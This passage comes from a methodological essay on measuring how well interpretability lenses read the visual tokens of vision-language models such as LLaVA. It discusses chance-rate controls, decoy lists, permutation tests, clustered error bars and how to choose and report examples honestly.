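Other interpretability researchers have had similar problems when using AI models to check explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on parts of language models and described what each part did. GPT-5 then matched each description to one that human researchers had published for the same task. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with the experts.

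Closer inspection gave three reasons to doubt the score. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new passages it attended most strongly to that word only 42% of the time. An accurate description of that component could therefore count as an error, just as "swe" counts as a mismatch for the label "person". Claude could also reproduce the published account of one task without running any experiments, and GPT-5 showed signs of remembering it too. Another task had only two published descriptions to choose from, so a match by chance was quite likely.

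Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing randomly shuffled results with the real ones for the task that Claude remembered. The agent's score fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Smaller proportions made little difference, either because the agent relied on memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

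A model judging random patches is unlikely to have memorized a published answer, but it could base its scores on the whole scene with little regard for the box. A researcher could test this by keeping the photograph and the five words the same and moving the box to another part of the image. If the judge still labels the same words concrete, it is scoring the photograph rather than the patch. Abstract and global words are less useful here because many of them should still qualify under Krojer and colleagues' prompt after the box moves.

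*DECODE* (2026) describes a common circularity in automated interpretability, in which language models both write the explanations and grade them, with no known right answer to compare against. Lenses avoid part of this problem because their words come from a matrix multiplication or a search, not from a model writing an explanation, but there is still no complete set of correct answers to score those words against. *DECODE* treats agreement between independent explanations as a sign of reliability, and a patch study could similarly have several judge models vote. But the judges may all be too lenient, as two human annotators may be, so their agreement on "luxury" for a tablecloth would be weak evidence that the match is correct.

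Object labels can provide a small independent check on the judge. If the lens returns "dog" on a patch that COCO's annotators outlined as a dog, a rejection is almost certainly a mistake. Counting these rejections helps estimate how often the judge misses easy matches. Labels can't show whether the judge was wrong to accept "luxury", so people still have to look at the patches to measure that kind of mistake.

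## Measuring the match rate that chance would give

Even a judge that never makes a mistake will accept some matches that occur by chance. If a lens returned "white" for every patch of every photograph, the word would fit plates, clouds, shirts and many walls, and an annotator who followed the rule would be right to accept it each time it fit. These matches don't show that the lens's output depends on the image. Correcting for judge error doesn't remove them, because the annotator judged them correctly.

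The chance rate is the match rate that would occur if the decoded tokens had no connection with the patch, and a match rate means little without it. Suppose one team counts only words for things inside the marked square and reports 40%, while another also counts words for anything elsewhere in the photograph and reports 60%. If their chance rates are 15% and 45%, the second team's result is weaker, because its match rate is only 15 points above chance, compared with 25 for the first team.

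### When any of five words may count

In the invented study, the researchers mix the 1,000 real patches with 400 decoys, which pair four new patches from each photograph with tokens from other photographs. The annotator accepts 64 of the decoys' 2,000 tokens, so a word fits by accident 3.2% of the time. That sounds negligible, but a patch has a match if any of its five tokens fits. If the tokens fit independently of one another, the chance of at least one fit is

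$$1-(1-0.032)^5\approx 0.15$$

or 15%. With only the top token it would be 3.2%, with ten tokens 28%, and with twenty tokens 48%. The real patches have a match rate of 40%, which exceeds chance by 25 percentage points.

Tokens in a real list are often not independent, since a lens may return both "Gold" and "gold". In the invented study, the 64 accidental fits fall in 60 of the 400 decoy lists, which is the 15% that the formula predicts. If the fits always came in pairs, they would fall in only 32 lists, and the chance rate would be 8%. Researchers should therefore count the decoy lists that contain a match instead of calculating the chance rate from single words.

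The 25 points also slightly understate the share of patches with a meaningful match, because some of those patches would have matched by accident anyway. If a share *r* of patches has a meaningful match and the rest match at the chance rate *c*, the observed rate is *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*. Solving for *r* gives

$$r=\frac{0.40-0.15}{1-0.15}\approx 0.29$$

This assumes that an uninformative list matches as often as a decoy does. It may match less often, because many uninformative lists consist of commas and fragments, while decoys also include good lists from other photographs.

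### Tokens from another image

Decoys are one of several controls, and each tests a different claim:

| Control | What stays the same | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from another image | The patch, the annotator and the kinds of words the lens returns | The words have something to do with this photograph |
| Tokens from another patch of the same image | All of these, and the photograph | The words describe this patch and not only the scene |
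| Random words of equal frequency | The patch and how common the words are | The lens does better than common words would |
| A barely trained projector | The photographs, the image encoder, the language model and the lens | The readings depend on what the projector learned |

The chance rate in the first control depends on the choice of the other photograph. A kitchen shown with tokens from another kitchen will have more accidental matches than a kitchen shown with tokens from a beach. Drawing the other photograph at random from the same collection is a sensible default, because the chance rate then reflects how similar the photographs in the study are. Accidental matches also depend on position. "Sky" will fit many patches in the top row of any outdoor scene, because the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. If the tokens come from the same position in the other photograph, the chance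 rate includes these matches.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a version of this control in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They argue that language models represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the inputs are text, code, images or sound. To test this on images, they took 1,000 captioned COCO photographs. For each patch, they added up the probabilities that the logit lens gave to the nouns in the photograph's caption, then did the same with an unrelated caption, adjusting for the number of nouns. On average, the nouns from the photograph's own caption scored higher, both in LLaVA and in Chameleon, another model that takes images and text.

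This is good evidence that the lens responds to the photograph. The unrelated caption was always the one that shared the fewest nouns with the right caption. This made the test easier, but captions are short, so a random one would often have shared few nouns anyway. More importantly, Wu and colleagues compared probabilities, not ranks, so the result doesn't measure how often a reader would see a fitting word among the top five.

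### Another patch of the same image

A lens could pass the first control by returning "kitchen", "stove" and "steel" on every patch of a kitchen. Pairing each patch with tokens from another patch of the same photograph would reveal this. Suppose the researchers in the invented study add 400 such items and the annotator finds a match in 112 of them, or 28%. Of the 25 points above chance, 13 come from words that would match just as well elsewhere in the photograph, and only 12 depend on the patch.

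The other patch should be at least three rows or columns away, so that the two marked squares don't overlap. The control is still rather strict. If a dog fills half the photograph, "fur" is a correct reading of both its back and its leg, and it still counts as a match when the two patches' lists are swapped. The 12 points are therefore a cautious estimate of how much one can learn from the lens about individual patches.

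The control also needs a matching rule that rejects words for things elsewhere in the photograph. Krojer and colleagues counted such words as matches, so swapping lists between patches of the same photograph would barely lower their match rate.

Wu and colleagues also compared logit-lens readings of individual patches with the patches' labels. In COCO, people have divided whole photographs into labelled segments, and a patch received a segment's label if the segment covered more than half of the patch's pixels. In LLaVA, the logit lens gave this label a much higher probability than a randomly chosen category, whose probability was close to zero. In Chameleon, the label had a higher probability than the random category in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

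The LLaVA comparison can't establish that the lens reading identifies what a patch shows, because the random category it uses as a baseline is usually absent from the whole photograph. If the lens gave "zebra" a high probability on every patch of a savannah photograph, "zebra" would still score higher than a random label such as "toaster" on the zebra patches. A better baseline would be the label of another segment in the same photograph, such as "grass".

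Veikherman and colleagues built this kind of comparison into their method. They trained a classifier to detect whether a model has encoded an object, using scores from patches inside the box around the object as positive examples and scores from patches outside it as negative ones. Both sets come from the same photograph, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising the scene. A box usually includes some background, which makes the two sets harder to tell apart.

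How well the logit lens locates objects depends on the model and the measure. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) tested it on two sizes of Qwen3-VL in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They scored each patch by the highest probability that the object's name reached in any layer, marked the patches above a threshold, and compared them with the object's outline. The overlap score is the number of patches in both areas divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

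For comparison, they passed the visual tokens through the weights of randomly chosen attention heads (the units that carry out attention in each layer) before applying the lens. In the larger model, the average overlap was 0.161 for the plain logit lens and 0.167 for the random heads. The logit lens had the higher average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, at 0.374 compared with 0.302. In the smaller model, the logit lens was clearly ahead on both measures, with an overlap of 0.223 compared with 0.157.

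Random heads are not a pure chance control, because their weights come from the trained model and may preserve information about the picture. A tie with them is still a reason not to read a map of decoded words too literally. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the scores are low partly because models store general information about the image in a few arbitrary visual tokens. Such a token could decode to "outdoors" on a patch of plain wall, and the same-image control would correctly keep that word from counting in the lens's favor.

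### Random words and absent objects

Words drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary make a poor control. LLaVA 1.5 has 32,000 vocabulary items, and many are fragments or foreign words. Five random items would almost never fit a patch, so nearly any lens would beat them. A fairer control replaces each decoded token with a word that is about as common in ordinary text, so "bench" might become "ladder". This control can still be too easy to beat, because many common words, such as "policy", name things that a photograph can't show.

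A stricter version draws each replacement from all the tokens that the lens returned in the study. This keeps colour words and commas as frequent as they were in the lens's output but breaks up the lists. Repeated words such as "Gold" and "gold" then end up on different patches, which spreads the accidental matches over more lists, so the chance rate will usually be somewhat higher than with intact lists from other photographs.

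For a closed group of words, such as colours, one well-chosen alternative can be enough to estimate the chance match rate. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and checked how often the right colour was the top token, using "white" as the baseline. In the best middle layers, the right colour came top for slightly more than 20% of patches. The prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, which could have made colour words more likely at the image patches. The baseline accounts for this because "white" would also have become more likely.

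Researchers can also keep the word and change the photograph, so that a word that scores high on every picture gains no advantage. Jiang and colleagues used this control with 5,000 COCO photographs and two models, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. For each of COCO's 80 object names, they took the highest probability that the logit lens gave it at any patch in any layer. This maximum was higher for objects in the photograph than for absent ones. Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test one layer at a time and found that the plain logit lens began to separate present from absent objects only in the late layers. Both studies took the maximum over the whole image, so they show that the lens can detect an object but not that it finds the right patch.

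Mentioning an object in the prompt can also affect its score. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separated this effect from that of the object's presence in the image. It used the smaller version of LLaVA 1.5, placed the question before the image, and relied mainly on a Jacobian lens. This technique, from the AI company Anthropic, estimates which words would become more likely in the model's output if the vector changed slightly. At the image patches, the median rank was 16 for the names of objects in the photograph, 111 for absent objects that the question mentioned, and 430 for absent objects that it didn't mention.

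The plain logit lens gave median ranks of about 11 for present objects and 282 and 3,142 for the two kinds of absent object. If 282 is the rank for absent objects that were mentioned and 3,142 for those that were not, mentioning an absent object improved its rank about elevenfold. A study that asked only about present objects would wrongly attribute some of this improvement to the picture. The median present object ranked outside the top five with either lens, so a top-five rule would miss at least half of the present objects.

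These figures come from one model, 39 images and 13 categories, so the exact ranks could easily change with more photographs. The post doesn't explain how the ranks from 576 patches were combined. The separation between present and absent objects is more trustworthy than the exact ranks, because Jiang and colleagues found it in a much larger sample.

A different experiment in the same post subtracts each word's average score across images to correct for words that score high on every image. This would push "white" and "background" down a logit-lens list, but it also changes which words reach the top five. Anyone who uses this correction should apply it to the decoys as well.

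### A projector with too little training, or the wrong kind

Another control replaces the trained projector with a barely trained one, to test whether the readings depend on what the projector learned about connecting images with language. (Other interpretability studies go further and randomise the whole model.) Krojer and colleagues retrained the projector between CLIP and OLMo from scratch and applied LatentLens at several points during training. After 100 steps, when the projector had seen only 800 examples, their judge model still classed 11.7% of visual tokens as interpretable, compared with 71.3% for the finished projector.

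They call the early figure near-random. It is a useful baseline because it includes both the judge's leniency and accidental fits. If the early lists contained no information, leniency and accidental fits together would produce matches for about 12% of visual tokens. The earlier illustration assumed a higher rate, 15.6%, for the judge's wrong acceptances alone, but the judge may find words from a barely trained projector unusually easy to reject.

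For the same reason, 12% may be too low a chance rate for the finished model. With a trained projector, the lens tends to produce common picture words such as "building", which fit many photographs by accident, so word lists swapped between photographs might well match more often. The 12% also can't be subtracted from the logit lens's 24%, because it comes from a different lens that produces different words.

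The average also varied by layer. After 1,000 steps it was 28.1% overall, but 67% in the first two layers and 17% in the deeper ones. A control from one layer could therefore be badly wrong for another.

The model that Krojer and colleagues trained to answer only "top" or "bottom" is a different kind of control. Its projector received full training, but on a task that hardly required language. Its match rate was still about 38%, or 42% when the language model was also trained. For each patch, they compared the five closest words with those from the original model. On average, 2.5 of the five were the same when they repeated the original training with a different random seed, but none were the same with the top-or-bottom task.

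The 38% match rate may be higher than chance, even though the words that matched were so generic. The model had learned something about pictures and had to find the object to answer the question, so "upper" on a patch near the top could be a correct reading of what it encoded. Decoy word lists from other images would help to settle this. If the same words appeared all over every photograph, the decoys would also match about 38% of the time, and the excess over chance would be close to zero.

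### A permutation test

A match rate above chance could still be luck. A permutation test measures how often randomly reassigning the tokens to the patches would give at least as many matches as the real assignment. Suppose four patches show a cloud, a dog, a brick wall and a plate, and the lens returns "cloud", "dog", "brick" and "plate". There are 24 ways to assign the words to the patches, and only one gives four matches, so random assignment would do as well one time in 24, or about 4%.

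If the lens had returned "white" for both the cloud and the plate, two of the 24 assignments, or about 8%, would give four matches. If it had returned "background" for all four patches, and the rule accepted that word, every assignment would give four matches. The match rate would be 100% in all three cases, but in the last case it would not be evidence that the lens had read anything from the patches.

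For the invented study, the test works like this:

1. Score the 1,000 patches with their own lists and count the matches. There are 400.
2. Shuffle the lists between photographs, so that each photograph receives all ten lists from one randomly chosen photograph. The ten stay together because lists from the same photograph resemble one another.
3. Score the 1,000 new pairs under the same rule and count the matches.
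4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled counts.
5. Count the shuffles with at least 400 matches, add one for the real arrangement, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

With a chance rate of 15%, the shuffled counts would be around 150. If none reached 400, the p-value would be 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles. To test whether the words describe the patch and not only the scene, the researchers would instead shuffle the ten lists among the ten patches within each photograph.

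No annotator could score 999 shuffles of 1,000 patches, but a judge model could, because it would need to score each of the 100,000 different pairs of patch and list only once. A program would then look up the answers for every shuffle.

With hand annotation, the researchers can use the decoys they already have. Each photograph has ten real items and four decoys, and the annotator found 460 matches among all 1,400 items. A program shuffles the labels "real" and "decoy" within each photograph, keeps the annotator's answers fixed, and recalculates the difference between the two match rates. In most shuffles the difference would be less than six points in either direction, far below the observed 25. This version is less strict because it treats the ten lists from a photograph as independent.

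A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. In a study of this size, a match rate about five percentage points above chance would usually give a p-value below 0.05, even though readers would learn very little about most patches from the lens.

### What the controls leave untested

A lens can pass all of these tests with words that come from association. A model that recognises a kitchen may encode "kettle" at a blurred patch on the stove because stoves often have kettles on them. If the patch does show a kettle, the word fits it better than it fits other patches or other photographs, so the reading passes every control. Testing for this requires pictures that break the association, like the blue bananas that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used.

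Decoys also give an accurate chance rate only if the annotator treats them like real lists. If she sees "sand", "wave" and "surf" listed for a picture of a kitchen, she may recognise the decoy and reject a doubtful fragment that she would have accepted in a list she thought was real. The measured chance rate would then be too low and the excess over chance too high. A judge model that scores each item in a separate request can't spot decoys by comparing them with other items, but it may still detect that a list doesn't fit the scene.

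Visual tokens may contain information even when their match rate is no better than chance, because the lens may fail to read it. Feucht and colleagues found this in early layers, where the plain logit lens returned mostly noise. When they passed the same vectors through the combined weights of attention heads that the model uses to read printed text, and then applied the lens, fitting words appeared from the first layer.

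The controls also don't test whether the model uses what the lens reads. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied whether their readings affect the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong experiment, LLaVA answered "yes" for all 39 images when asked whether an absent object, such as a lamp, was in the picture, although the lens ranked the absent object's name well below the names of objects that were there.

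## Reporting the match rate and choosing the examples

After annotation, the researcher summarizes thousands of answers in a few numbers and a figure. A 40% match rate could come from a useful lens or a useless one, depending on which patches she counted, which words she accepted and how often decoys matched.

A reader can judge the match rate if the researcher also reports the number of patches and photographs, the matching rule, the rate at every layer she read, the rate expected by chance, the spread across photographs, any exclusions, and an uncertainty interval. The rule should appear in full, along with the prompt if a model scored the matches. Krojer and colleagues printed theirs, so anyone can see how broad its abstract category is.

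The rates for single layers matter because an average can hide the main result. When Krojer and colleagues added the tuned lens's correction to the logit lens in OLMo and CLIP, the average match rate fell by only nine points. The correction helped in the early layers but cut the rate by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31, where the plain logit lens works best.

### Denominators

Suppose the researchers in the invented study dropped 250 patches because the lens returned only punctuation and unprintable tokens for them. The 400 matches would then be out of 750 patches instead of 1,000, and the match rate would rise from 40% to 53%. If the researchers report how many patches they dropped and why, readers can recalculate the rate with those patches included.

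People can also drop the denominator when they repeat a result. In Krojer and colleagues' phrase study, context helped in 64% of 50 examples, all of which the judge model had already accepted. Retelling this as "context helps for 64% of patches" would leave out that selection. If the judge accepted the top result for 60% of all visual tokens, context would help for about 38% of them (0.64 × 60%). The 60% is an assumption, because the published rate of 68% counts a match on any of the top five words.

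The comparison also favored the lens's phrase, because almost any phrase gives a reader more information than a single word. A stricter test would compare the lens's phrase with a random phrase containing the same word. Krojer and colleagues print such random phrases beside 12 of their examples. For one patch, the lens returned "five stars on the side of the bus", and the random phrase was "the stars below the plane". Annotators who didn't know which phrase came from the lens could have scored pairs like this one.

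The average match rate also depends on whether photographs or patches are weighted equally. If one photograph has ten object patches, five of which match, and another has 90, nine of which match, the average of the two photographs' rates is 30%, but only 14% of all the patches match. Neo and colleagues averaged over photographs. They had chosen objects of similar size, so the two methods probably give similar rates for their data, but the difference could be large in a study with objects of all sizes.

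An average over models can hide even more. Krojer and colleagues' 68% covers 15 models. For the six existing ones, the average rate with their lens ranged from 33–35% in two large models to 86% in the smaller version of Molmo. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that most visual tokens are interpretable "across all studied models and all layers". They added five of the six existing models during peer review, so they may have written that sentence earlier. For anyone who wants to use the lens on a large model, the figures for single models are more useful than the average.

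### Intervals and clustered samples

A different sample of photographs would give a somewhat different match rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in claims about a model's internal mechanisms. An interval around the match rate shows how much it might vary between samples, but it can't correct for a lenient matching rule or a poor choice of photographs.

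If the 1,000 patches in the invented study were independent, the standard error of the match rate would be

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{1000}}\approx0.0155$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 40% plus or minus 3.0 points. But each photograph supplies ten patches, and patches from the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. The logit lens may return "dog" and "grass" for nearly every patch of a dog on a lawn, but commas for a dark photograph of machinery.

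Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes how to allow for this when the questions in a test of a language model come in groups, for instance several about one passage. His formula adds a term for every pair of items from the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}d\,d'}$$

Here *n* is the number of patches, and the sum counts every pair of patches from the same photograph once. For each pair, *d* and *d*′ are the two patches' scores (1 for a match, 0 for a failure) minus the overall match rate. With a match rate of 40%, two matches in one photograph add 0.36 to the sum (0.6 × 0.6), two failures add 0.16, and a match and a failure subtract 0.24. If matches and failures were scattered at random, these contributions would roughly cancel out.

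When every photograph supplies *m* patches and the correlation between patches from the same photograph is *ρ*, the formula simplifies to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=SE\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the invented study, *ρ* is 0.3, so the margin of error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92. The match rate is then 40% plus or minus 5.8 points, about as precise as a rate from 270 independent patches.

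Counting the matches in each photograph gives the same margin of error and also shows how much the photographs vary. In the invented study, 14 photographs have no match, 33 have one to three, 30 have four to six, 19 have seven to nine, and four have a match on all ten patches. The standard deviation of these counts is 3.0. Dividing it by the square root of the number of photographs, 100, gives a standard error of 0.30 matches in ten, or 3.0 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 5.8 again. If the patches had been independent, fewer than one photograph in 100 would have had no match.

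Annotating more patches from the same 100 photographs would barely reduce the margin. Twenty patches per photograph would lower it from 5.8 points to 5.6, and no number of patches could bring it below 5.3. Taking five patches from each of 200 photographs would lower it to 4.5 without adding any judgements, although the annotator would have to study twice as many scenes.

The correlation has to be estimated from the data, because it varies a great deal. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. He recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of items. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic advises clustering on whatever unit the researchers drew at random, which in a patch study is usually the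 photograph. Repeated answers about the same item don't count as new items, so the sample is still 1,000 patches after the second annotator judges 200 of them.

The excess over chance needs its own interval because the chance rate is also an estimate. With 400 decoys, four per photograph, and a within-image correlation of 0.1, the chance rate is 15% plus or minus 4.0 points. The excess is 25 points, plus or minus 7.1, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Miller recommends comparing scores on the same items as pairs, which usually narrows the interval. Pairing may help here because both the real lists and the decoys may match often in the same photograph, such as one full of white walls. If the two rates had a correlation of 0.3 across photographs, the margin would fall to 6.0 points.

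With 100 patches per model and layer, Krojer and colleagues' single-layer match rates have a margin of error of about nine points at 68%, even without clustering. Averaging over nine layers would reduce the margin to about three points if all 900 judgements were independent. But if the same 100 patches were used at every layer, the judgements are related, because visual tokens in the models the team trained change little between the input and the middle layers. A patch that is hard to read at layer 4 will often be hard to read at layer 8, so the margin for one model's average is between three and nine points.

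The usual formula also works poorly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it suits tests with thousands of items and should not be used below a few hundred. In the phrase study, context was misleading in four of 50 examples, or 8%. The usual formula gives an interval from just above 0% to about 16%, while the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 3% to 19%. Misleading context could therefore be more common than the usual formula suggests.

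*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces a conference checklist that includes a question about whether authors report correctly defined error bars. In the invented study, someone could answer yes in good faith and still report plus or minus 3.0. Writing "clustered by photograph" beside the interval tells readers how the researchers calculated it.

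### Selected, random and stratified figures

Most readers will remember the example pictures better than the interval around the match rate. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that many findings about how models work internally rest on small sets of examples or qualitative assessments, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

Neo and colleagues' main figure shows selected case studies from four photographs (someone in a sweater, a child in a go-kart, a switch and some apples), with words printed over some of the patches. The words come from a range of middle-to-late layers, so no single layer necessarily returned everything in a picture. The figure shows that the lens can return a detail such as "diam" as well as the name of a garment, and it includes an awkward case, the number words on the background of the apples. But Neo and colleagues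 were free to choose the photographs, patches and layers, so a reader can't infer a match rate from the figure.

They also link to an interactive demo with more examples. If a demo shows every patch at every layer, readers can choose both themselves and check, for example, the wall behind the sweater. Somebody still chose the photographs, though, and readers who browse will tend to stop at interesting patches, as researchers do. Demos are most useful to a sceptic who decides where to look before reading any tokens.

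Krojer and colleagues use both kinds of figure. The body of their paper compares two lenses on two patches and gives no rule for choosing them. An appendix shows 20 random examples, four at each of five depths, each from a model picked at random out of ten. Their own lens sometimes does badly in these. For example, one of its phrases contains "bear+person [ though that might not", which is unlikely to describe any patch. The examples show only the top three results for each lens, but the published rates count the top five, so a patch can look like a failure in the figure and still count as a match.

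Twenty random examples can also roughly check a match rate. A lens with a true rate of 68% would usually have between 9 and 18 matches among them, and one with a rate of 24% would have between 1 and 9. A sample this size can show a large difference between two lenses but can't distinguish 68% from 55%. Most of the examples come from the input or the first half of the model, where the logit lens rarely works, so they make the logit lens look worse than a random sample from late layers would.

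The 12 phrases printed beside random alternatives were chosen at random from the 50 examples that the judge model had already accepted. They fairly represent those 50 but provide no evidence about the patches that the judge rejected.

With only six or ten examples, a random draw may contain almost no matches or almost no failures. A stratified figure avoids this by drawing at random within each group. For the invented study, the researchers could draw four of the 400 matches and six of the 600 failures, which preserves the match rate of 40%. Showing five of each would let readers study the failures just as easily, but the caption would then have to state the true rate. It would also help to include a decoy that the annotator accepted, such as the word "white" taken from a photograph of a beach and paired with a patch of plate, so that readers can see what an accidental match looks like.

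### What a random draw does not prevent

A researcher who dislikes a random draw of six patches can draw again. At a match rate of 40%, a random set of six contains at least five matches about 4% of the time, so trying 25 random seeds gives her a 65% chance of finding such a set. This takes about a minute, and she could still truthfully describe the patches as randomly drawn in the caption.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the draw in a related task, in which an automated pipeline describes directions in a language model's internal vectors and scores the descriptions. Five draws for the same direction produced five descriptions, from "Biographical information, often including names" to "Specific names, places, or technical terms". The descriptions' results on one of the four scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. The draw with the best result on that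 score had the worst on another, so a researcher free to choose both the draw and the score would have many chances to find a good result. This is a single example, and although the logit lens itself involves no such randomness, the choice of patches does.

Researchers who draw patches at random can still choose the model. They could try five models, keep the one with the most readable tokens, and then sample its patches at random. Krojer and colleagues prevented this within their set of ten models by picking the model at random for each example. Stating the rule for choosing models also works. Krojer and colleagues said that they tested the tuned lens on the three combinations with the lowest logit-lens rates and the one with the highest, so readers know that these four aren't typical.

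Publishing the seed lets others repeat the draw but doesn't show that it was the first. Hinns and colleagues similarly argue that checks after the fact offer only limited protection for explanations in general, and they call for constraints, set in advance, on how people specify, generate and report explanations. One way to do this is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated document before decoding anything. The document fixes the photographs, patches, layer, matching rule and controls, which result will be the main one, and how the researchers will choose the figure's examples.

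Preregistration is easier to evade here than in a clinical trial, because the model and photographs are public and researchers can decode the tokens before they preregister. They can make this harder by committing to take the random seed from a future event, such as the following week's public lottery draw. They can still explore other layers and rules if they label those results as exploratory. For a first look at a new lens, it is enough to say in the caption that the examples were chosen by hand.

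Releasing the annotations helps even when the study wasn't preregistered. A useful file has a row for every decoded token, with the photograph's identifier, the patch's position, the layer, the token and any completion or translation, each annotator's answer, and whether the list was a decoy. A reader who thinks "kitchen" should count as a match for a kettle patch can then change the rule and recalculate the match rate, its interval and kappa. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers report human evaluation, notes that researchers increasingly use human evaluation to check judge models. When a judge model produces the match rate, readers also need the human answers to check the judge's error rates.

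### An audit of ten interpretability papers

In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu examined a different omission by auditing ten interpretability papers that use causal language, such as claiming that a particular group of components produces a behaviour. Such a claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support it. For example, researchers who replace part of a model's internal state and see the answer change may be assuming that the replacement didn't activate another pathway that is normally inactive.

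None of the ten papers had a section setting out these assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four didn't state them. By Lin and Liu's criteria, none tested whether its claim could be false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as how much an intervention changed the output, without separating it from the assumptions needed to interpret it causally.

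Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so they don't claim that the counts represent the field. They then had two people code 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They coded none of the 30 as having a dedicated section, but an abstract would rarely reveal one, so this adds little to the first result. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. They released the evidence and justification for each of the ten papers, so a reader can dispute any decision.

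A match rate isn't a causal claim, so most of their proposed rules don't apply to it. Their first rule, to state in the abstract what kind of claim the paper makes, is still useful. The annotations can support "The lens returned a fitting word for 40% of patches", which describes fit, but not "The model recognises 40% of patches", which suggests something about how the model works.

### The results paragraph of the invented study

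The researchers in the invented study could report their results like this:

> The logit lens's top five tokens at layer 26 of LLaVA 1.5 (smaller version) included at least one that fit the patch for 400 of 1,000 patches, a match rate of 40% (95% interval 34% to 46%, clustered by photograph). The patches came from 100 randomly drawn COCO validation photographs, ten per photograph, and these counts include every patch drawn. Token lists from other photographs matched 60 of 400 patches, a chance rate of 15%, so the excess over chance is 25 points (interval 18 to 32). Token lists from distant patches of the same photograph matched 112 of 400, or 28%, so 12 points of the match rate depend on the patch. Fourteen photographs had no matches, and four had a match on all ten patches. Without colour words, the match rate is 31% and the chance rate is 9%. Two annotators agreed on 80% of 200 shared patches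 (kappa 0.58). A judge model using the same rule, with hand checks at four other layers, gave match rates from 3% at layer 2 to 42% at layer 28. The figure shows four matches and six failures, drawn at random within each group with the registered seed. The data release contains the matching rule, the judge's prompt, all decoded tokens and every annotator's answers. The match rate measures how often a decoded token fits its patch, and this study did not test whether LLaVA uses the information.

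## Testing what a match shows about the model

Even with careful annotation, a match rate can't establish that a patch's vector carries information about the thing named, or that the model uses that information when it answers. Researchers need a test that can detect content the lens misses to show what the vector carries. They also have to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes, which shows what the model uses.

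### Content that the lens misses

In the invented study, 600 of the 1,000 patches had no match. That doesn't mean their vectors carry nothing, because other methods can read many vectors on which the logit lens fails. Krojer and colleagues compared the plain logit lens with the tuned lens and their own LatentLens on four combinations of language model and image encoder. Their judge model classed these shares of visual tokens as interpretable, averaged over layers:

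| Combination | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The judge may have been more lenient towards LatentLens's whole words, but leniency is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The tuned lens should help when a middle layer uses different coordinates from the final one. For each layer it learns a matrix *W* and a vector *b*, and applies the output matrix to *h* + *Wh* + *b* instead of *h*. Krojer and colleagues trained these corrections on about 1.15 million visual tokens. The corrections are trained to match the final layer's prediction, which may be why three of the four combinations got worse. At a text position, that prediction is a sensible guess at the next word, but nobody trained the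 model to predict anything at an image patch. If the final prediction there is a comma, a successful correction will return a comma from the earlier layers too, even when the vector also encodes "bench". Removing directions common to all text can have the opposite effect. In examples from *When Language Overwrites Vision*, it replaced punctuation with "bench".

Krojer and colleagues also found a reason why the logit lens works poorly in early layers. When they compared visual tokens with stored text vectors from several layers, visual tokens at the input were often closest to text vectors from the middle layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, for example, most of the nearest text vectors came from layer 8. Visual tokens then changed slowly. Their cosine similarity to their own input vectors (1 means the same direction) often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text it often fell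 below 0.4 by layer 4. Much of the content that the logit lens reveals in late layers may therefore have been present at the input, and the layer where a word first appears may not be the layer where the model identifies what the patch shows.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, also argue that the logit lens misses information in earlier layers, but their own results for those layers are less encouraging. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2, a small language model, and trained only the connection. They read the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text vectors. For each of 1,000 images, they took the three most active directions across all visual tokens, excluding those active on too many inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the directions' descriptions strongly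 matched something in the image. The share of images with a match rose steeply with depth and levelled off only around layer 18 of 26.

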